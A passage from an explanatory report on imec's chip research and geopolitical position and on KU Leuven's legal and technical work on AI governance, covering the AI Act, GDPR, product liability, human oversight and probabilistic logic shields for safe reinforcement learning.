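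Imec also can't simply keep its results to itself, because the companies in a joint programme share the cost of early research and can all use the results. In an experiment from June 2026, for example, imec, ASML and TSMC made transistors from two-dimensional materials, films only a few atoms thick, on a full-size 300-millimetre wafer. Engineers hope that such films will replace silicon in very small transistors, where silicon has trouble switching the current off completely. The team made both of the complementary transistor types that digital circuits need, at a pitch of 50 nanometres. *Post-silicon era gets closer* (James, 2026) reports that the team printed the 28-nanometre gates with EUV and used standard production tools throughout, and that 94% of the devices worked.

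A 94% share of working transistors is high for an experiment but far too low for a product. If each transistor has a 94% chance of working, independently of the others, a circuit of just 100 transistors has a 0.2% chance of working. TSMC still gets an early look at what may come after silicon, and ASML can show customers that its machines can handle the new materials. Imec gains experience it can use in its work with other companies, including Intel. If these transistors ever reach mass production, it will probably happen first in Taiwan. Europe would then earn money from the machines, and imec would have paying partners for the next round of research, but Europe would have no obvious way to stop TSMC from using what it had learned.

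Imec prefers open cooperation. Cytera and Oversteyns report that Van den hove told visiting journalists that "de-connecting" the industry was impossible. A modern chip takes more than 1,000 manufacturing steps, 300 materials and up to 16,000 suppliers. Van den hove wants the EU to work closely with its allies instead of seeking self-sufficiency, and has warned that duplicating research between Europe and the United States would be inefficient.

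Imec has a commercial interest in saying so, since it depends on global partnerships. But Cytera and Oversteyns also count more than fifty choke points in the chip supply chain, most of them outside Europe. China dominates the refining of gallium and germanium. Any government that exploits its own choke point has to expect others to do the same. *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026) points out that European companies suffered too when Beijing restricted rare earth exports in 2025 in response to American trade measures.

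The United States may also use Europe's choke point before Europe does. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would hold ASML to the same restrictions as its American competitors, under threat of sanctions. Reiners expects that it would effectively stop ASML from servicing its machines in China and from selling new ones there. Those sales account for about a fifth of ASML's revenue. The White House could decide how strictly to enforce the act.

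*Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Dutch government thinks the US bill goes too far and would hurt European industry. *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the EU has told Washington not to impose its China restrictions on Europe. The dispute is about ASML's machines, not imec's research, but it suggests that Washington has at least as much leverage here as Brussels. Bologa's more modest advice, to protect and expand the parts of the industry in which Europe already leads, is more convincing than the idea of using imec as a weapon.

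### The Egmont Institute's proposals

De Decker and Loiseau also call imec a choke point, but they worry that Belgium doesn't control it and could end up as a "high-value subcontractor". Their most relevant proposal is that Belgium should demand a single EU position on chip export controls, before it becomes collateral damage in the separation of the American and Chinese industries. They also want Belgium to:

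- take a leading role in shaping Chips Act 2.0;
- connect its chip policy to industries such as health, energy and cars;
- train more specialists and admit more from abroad, for instance with a "semiconductor visa";
- make more private savings available to chip companies, and press the EU to put in more of its own money;
- plan for the gradual return of advanced chip manufacturing;
- raise spending on research and innovation from 3.32% to 4% of GDP.

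A common EU export policy would give Belgium more weight than it has alone. It would be difficult to agree on, since member states decide on export licences themselves and Belgium has even passed that power to its regions. Imec would also still be subject to American rules as long as it relies on American technology.

New European customers would probably do more for imec's independence, but they would take longer to appear. Patrick Vandenameele, Van den hove's successor, made a similar point in May 2026. *Imec CEO calls for stronger AI design push in EU's Chips Act* (Sterling, 2026) reports that he wants Europe to create its own AI chip designers in a market that American companies dominate.

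### New sites in allied countries

Imec's expansion abroad has so far consisted mostly of small teams. In 2023 it signed a memorandum with Purdue University and the state of Indiana. The three were to invest equally, but Purdue University's *US-Europe semiconductors collaboration milestone as Purdue, imec, Indiana announce partnership* gives no amount. Imec was to have a presence at the university's nanotechnology centre, with equipment that would complement Leuven's. In October 2025 imec opened an office in San Jose, California.

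Two photonics sites followed in November 2026. In Sapporo, Japan, imec is setting up a team that should grow to about 15 researchers and engineers over five years, according to Evertiq's *Imec sets up first R&D base in Japan, in Hokkaido* (2026). The team, which Japan's economy ministry supports, will work on optical connections placed in the same package as the processor. Imec expects this to help companies such as Rapidus, which is trying to bring advanced chip production back to Japan. In Espoo, Finland, imec opened offices and an optical laboratory, as Design & Reuse's *Imec launches new Finnish Photonics R&D centre* reports.

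The Málaga project is much bigger. The plan includes a 2,000 m² cleanroom, about a sixth the size of the one in Leuven, with 60 machines for 300-millimetre wafers and jobs for 200 people. Imec wants to use it for research and low-volume production of special components, such as those for health care and cars. The machines will cost €267 million, according to *Malaga set to begin construction of IMEC nanoelectronics centre in 2027* (Vallejo, 2026). Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation (2026) puts the national government's commitment at €500 million, and *Imec Málaga* (Gómez Payo, 2026) puts total public investment at more than €630 million.

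Construction of the Málaga centre has not started. Three Spanish companies won the €168 million contract to design and build it in June 2026, as Bolsamania's *OHLA, Sando e Itercon construirán el nuevo centro del IMEC en Málaga* (2026) reports. In September Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, expected work to begin in the first quarter of 2027. By November the expected start had moved to the second quarter, with completion expected at the start of 2028.

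That leaves less than a year to put up the building, and imec then has to install and test the machines. As of mid-November, the Spanish government was looking into which companies could supply them. In 2025, Bologa gave 2029 as the opening date, and that still seems more realistic.

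## What have KU Leuven's lawyers and computer scientists contributed to AI governance?

Imec must follow rules set by governments in Brussels and Washington. KU Leuven's lawyers study such rules and sometimes try to change them. They write mainly about the AI Act and the older data protection and liability laws that apply alongside it. The Centre for IT and IP Law (CiTiP), part of the university's Faculty of Law and Criminology, has more than 80 researchers, according to AI4Europe's *KU Leuven Centre for IT and IP law*. The university's computer scientists work on how to build AI systems that follow safety rules.

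### What the AI Act requires so far

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI that threaten people's rights, such as manipulating them or scoring them unfairly. High-risk systems are legal under strict conditions. They include software for uses listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and safety components of products that the EU already regulates, such as lifts (Annex I). The rules for chatbots and image generators are lighter and concern transparency, while most other systems are subject to hardly any rules. General-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have their own rules.

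Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. An organisation that uses the system is a deployer. If a bank buys software to assess loan applications, the developer is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Deployers must also, for example, disclose deepfakes and inform people when a system is used to recognise their emotions, as Houthoff's *AI Act* explains.

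Providers of high-risk systems have the most duties. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) lists them as risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency and human oversight. Human oversight means a person must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. None of these duties applies yet. The table is based on the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

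| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First bans, and a duty to promote AI literacy among staff |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties; enforcement begins |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI for non-consensual sexual deepfakes and child abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems that were on the market before August |
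| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in Annex I products |

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July amendment to the Act, postponed the high-risk dates. The main reasons it gives are that the technical standards companies need were late and so were the national authorities. The amendment also softened the literacy duty, so that companies now have to support their employees' knowledge of AI rather than ensure that it is sufficient.

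Under the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most other AI systems, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). In July, the Commission also approved guidelines on the Act's transparency duties. They are not binding, but national authorities will probably use them as their main reference, according to Lexgo's *The AI Act's transparency obligations*.

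Peggy Valcke of CiTiP was one of three editors of *The EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act: A Commentary* (2024), which goes through the law article by article. Such a commentary helps lawyers and judges while there are hardly any court rulings on the law. Parts of the book are already out of date because the July amendment changed the literacy duty, the list of bans and the definition of a safety component.

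### Data protection

Until the high-risk duties apply, people who believe an AI system has treated them unfairly often have to rely on older law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, covers AI systems that process information about identifiable people. Pierre Dewitte of CiTiP explains how in *AI, Law and Policy* (Smuha, 2025), the legal part of a Cambridge handbook that Nathalie Smuha of KU Leuven edited.

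The GDPR covers more than many developers might expect. It still applies to a dataset after names are replaced with numbers if someone could recognise a person from, say, an unusual combination of gender and hobbies. A trained model can also count as personal data. Attackers can sometimes tell from a model's answers whether a particular person was in the training data, and in that case even sharing the model with another company falls under the GDPR.

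Since several companies may be involved, Dewitte splits the work into phases and looks at who decides the purpose and essential means in each. A developer that trains a model in order to sell it is responsible for the training data. If a bank then uses the model to predict which customers will default, the bank is responsible for its customers' data, although the developer knows far more about how the model works.

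The hardest conflict is over what personal data may be used for. An organisation has to specify why it collects the data, collect no more than it needs, and find a new legal basis to reuse it for an incompatible purpose. Developers of AI models often train on data that others collected for unrelated reasons. Clearview AI, for instance, copied photos from social media and other websites for a facial recognition search engine. The photos were public, but the people in them could not have expected this use. Regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the United Kingdom fined the company.

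Dewitte nevertheless calls it a myth that the GDPR must hold back AI. He considers its principles open enough for regulators to adapt them to new situations. This openness also leaves developers unsure what the principles require. Dewitte concedes that defining a purpose before collecting data is "not always realistic" for systems designed without a particular application in mind. That description fits today's general-purpose models fairly well. Some of the remedies he suggests are technical, such as removing variables that add little, training on data that stays with its owners, or running the finished model on the user's own device.

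The Italian regulator's treatment of ChatGPT partly supports him. The regulator temporarily banned the service and then allowed it back under conditions, so the law did adapt. But OpenAI had already trained the model, and conditions imposed afterwards do little for people whose data was used to train it.

### Who pays when AI causes harm

Jan De Bruyne has headed CiTiP since January 2024, according to his entry in FRIS, the Flemish research database. He specialises in liability. Someone claiming compensation normally has to prove that the other party was at fault or a product was defective, and that this caused the damage.

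De Bruyne and Wannes Ooms explain in the same handbook why this is so difficult with AI. The developer, the hardware maker, the data supplier and the user may all have contributed to an accident, and the victim rarely has access to the system. It may also be unclear what counts as a defect, since a diagnostic tool can give a wrong diagnosis without any obvious malfunction.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets courts help victims prove their case. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume the defect or the causal link. The victim must still show that the product contributed to the damage, and that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the damage.

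A company may therefore have to pay for harm it did not cause, because nobody can fully explain how its product behaved. This is a serious objection, especially for small developers that cannot afford long technical investigations. The reply is that the company can rebut the presumption, and usually knows its system much better than the victim does. De Bruyne and Ooms add that people might be reluctant to accept AI if its victims had less protection than victims of ordinary products. The reply seems convincing for injuries and damaged property, because someone has to bear the cost of the uncertainty and the company can spread it over all its customers.

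The argument has only partly succeeded in Brussels. The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Someone who loses only money, for example through an AI system's bad financial advice, cannot use the product directive and depends largely on national law. De Bruyne and Ooms had already warned that national courts might interpret even the common European terms differently.

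### Human oversight and the rule of law

Human oversight should catch mistakes before anyone has to go to court. The GDPR restricts decisions that a machine takes alone and that seriously affect a person, such as the automatic refusal of a loan. In Dewitte's reading, an organisation cannot get around this by putting an employee at the end of the process if that employee routinely uses the system's predictions and has no real influence over the outcome.

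AI agents make this test harder to pass because they carry out long series of actions, such as searching websites, writing code and placing orders. An employee who has to approve hundreds of steps will soon do so out of habit, while one who sees only the final result may be too late to prevent damage. It makes more sense to decide in advance which actions need approval, and to give the employee enough time and authority to refuse. De Bruyne takes part in an EU-funded project on "hybrid decision support", in which people and AI systems reach decisions together.

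Computer scientists at KU Leuven have studied models that can decline to answer, which is one way to decide which cases a person should review. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues review the methods in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2024). A model may decline because a case lies close to the border between two answers or differs too much from the training data. A person then handles the difficult cases. This only works if the model identifies those cases and doesn't decline so often that it saves no work.

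Smuha is more worried about governments. She works in KU Leuven's law faculty, but the handbook lists her under the university rather than CiTiP. Her book *Algorithmic Rule by Law* is about public authorities that use algorithms to apply or enforce the law. To turn a law into code, officials and programmers must settle questions that parliament left open. Citizens may never learn how they settled them, and judges will find those decisions hard to check. A government with bad intentions could also use such systems to rule through the law without being bound by it. Smuha thinks the EU's existing safeguards, including the AI Act, are inadequate.

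The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows that this can happen in a well-established democracy. The tax administration used a machine learning algorithm to look for fraud and unlawfully created inaccurate risk profiles. Thousands of supposed fraudsters lost their benefits.

Human officials can be arbitrary and prejudiced, while software applies the same criteria to everyone, which is a good reason not to reject automation altogether. But a mistake in the code affects every case until somebody finds it, not just the cases one official handles. Consistency is an advantage only if citizens and courts can find out what the criteria are and challenge them.

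### Trying out rules before they apply

The Knowledge Centre Data and Society brings legal research to the people who have to apply it. The OECD's *Knowledge Centre for Data and Society* (2025) describes how CiTiP contributes the legal expertise and works with two social science groups linked to imec: imec-SMIT at the VUB and imec-MICT at Ghent University. Researcher Thomas Gils is responsible for the centre's policy monitor and policy prototyping, according to the International Institute of Communications' *Thomas Gils*.

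Policy prototyping tests a draft rule by having participants write the documents it would require. Others then assess whether those documents are useful, and the organisers learn which parts of the rule need changes or guidance.

The centre did this in 2023 with two transparency duties in the draft AI Act. AI professionals wrote notices telling people that they are dealing with AI, and instructions for use, which providers of high-risk systems must supply to deployers. Gils, Frederic Heymans and Ooms published the results in *From Policy to Practice* (2024).

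Such an exercise can reveal problems that are easy to miss when reading the law. For example, instructions may contain everything the Act requires and still be useless to the recruiter or nurse who works with the system. The exercise is less informative about whether companies will comply, because the documents they write for a test have few consequences. The notices have been compulsory since August 2026, but the instructions will not be until December 2027 at the earliest, so there is still time to use the lessons.

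The centre's overall achievement is hard to judge. The people Van der Graaf and colleagues interviewed in 2023 were positive about it, but the evaluators did not measure whether it had improved anyone's knowledge of AI. They considered it inefficient that the centre and the Flemish AI Academy had separate steering groups with largely the same members. The new agreement Diependaele announced for 2026 is meant to build more legal and ethical expertise on AI.

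### Probabilistic logic shields

Leuven.AI's researchers also work on the technical side of trustworthy AI. One of their methods, the probabilistic logic shield, makes an AI system less likely to take dangerous actions while it learns. Yang, Marra, Rens and De Raedt introduced it in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023). In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and gradually prefers those that earn more reward. An agent rewarded for driving fast may learn to drive dangerously.

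Older shields simply block any action that breaks a safety rule. This works well if the agent knows exactly what is around it, but a camera may give only a 50% chance that there is an obstacle ahead. The Leuven shield uses that probability directly. A programmer writes the rules in a logical language, for example that accelerating towards an obstacle is unsafe. The program combines the rules with the camera's estimates and calculates how likely each action is to be safe. It then adjusts the agent's choices:

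new probability = old probability × safety of the action ÷ average safety of all actions

Suppose the agent would accelerate with probability 0.6 and brake with probability 0.4. Accelerating has a safety of 0.5 and braking a safety of 1.0. Multiplying each action's probability by its safety gives 0.30 and 0.40, which add up to an average safety of 0.70. Dividing both by 0.70 gives new probabilities of 0.43 and 0.57, so the agent now brakes more often than it accelerates.

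The calculation is smooth, meaning that a small change in the agent's preferences leads to a small change in the result, so the agent can learn through the shield with standard training methods. The researchers also add a penalty for unsafe behaviour, so that the agent learns to prefer safe actions itself and the shield has less to correct.

They tested the method in three simulated environments. In two, the agent collected stars while avoiding fire, which stayed in place in one and moved in the other. In the third, it had to drive a car around a track without going onto the grass. Agents with the new shield earned more reward and behaved more safely than agents with earlier kinds of shield.

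These are simple games, and the shield reduces danger without removing it. In the example, the chance of a safe action rises from 70% to about 79%. If the agent faced the same choice ten times and learned nothing, it would have only a 9% chance of getting through safely. The shield is also limited by its rules and sensors. It will not protect cyclists if nobody has written a rule about them, and a rule that covers only the next step can let the agent drive into a position where no safe action is left.

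Later research has dealt with some of this. In *Think Smart, Act SMARL!* (2024), Chatterji and Acar applied the shields to games with several agents, and the agents broke fewer rules and cooperated better. In *Relational Neurosymbolic Markov Models* (2025), De Smet, Venturato and colleagues at KU Leuven developed models that combine neural networks with logical rules over longer sequences of events, where earlier methods quickly became too slow. Shielding an agent that books travel or edits software would be much harder, because someone would first have to express "safe" as precise rules.

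### How much of this has influenced the law?

The clearest influence has come through people who worked on official committees. Valcke helped lead the committee that did the preparatory work for the 2024 AI convention of the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in Strasbourg. Smuha coordinated the expert group that wrote the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. The preamble to the AI Act refers to those guidelines and repeats their seven principles, including human agency and oversight. This links the group's work directly to the text of the law, although the group had 52 members and Smuha coordinated it for the European Commission, not for KU Leuven.

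The effect of consultations is less certain. In *How the EU Can Achieve Legally Trustworthy AI* (2021), Smuha, Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues criticised the Commission's draft of the AI Act, partly for giving too few rights to the people affected by AI. The final Act lets anyone complain to a national authority about a breach. Many other organisations had asked for similar changes, so their response may have helped, but it is impossible to tell how much.

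Most of the other work was published, but there is no evidence that it influenced AI governance. De Bruyne and two colleagues published an evaluation of the two liability proposals in 2023, after the Commission had written them. Lawyers may well use it when they apply the product directive, but that would not mean it shaped the directive. The shields have not become a legal requirement or a standard way to comply with the AI Act.

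### Does the money affect their independence?

CiTiP seems to depend less on imec's money than its links with imec might suggest. The Flemish research database shows ten of De Bruyne's eleven projects. The EU's Horizon programme funds five, the university's own budget three, and a Flanders-financed university research fund one. The Flemish economy and innovation department funded the tenth, which ended in 2023. Imec is not listed as a funder. The list covers only one researcher and gives no amounts, but it suggests that CiTiP's head would not lose most of his research if he annoyed imec or a Flemish minister.

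The Knowledge Centre is more exposed to outside influence, because the Flemish government funds it and decides whether to renew its agreement, and all three partners have ties to imec. Its task, according to VUB's *Knowledge Center Data & Society*, is to enable responsible, ethical and lawful uses of AI in Flanders. With that task, it can easily recommend a better way to use AI, but it may find it harder to conclude that a Flemish agency should not use AI at all.

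There is no sign that imec or the government has suppressed any of the research, but money could still subtly influence which questions researchers choose. Experts with no stake in the policy are also hard to find in a small region. *AI in Vlaanderen*, an overview of AI in Flanders by De Moor, De Vos and other researchers from KU Leuven and the VUB, discloses that all its authors take part in the Flemish AI programme. This disclosure is good practice and lets readers judge the overview accordingly. A right to publish without the government's approval and an evaluation by people from outside Flanders would be stronger safeguards for the Knowledge Centre.
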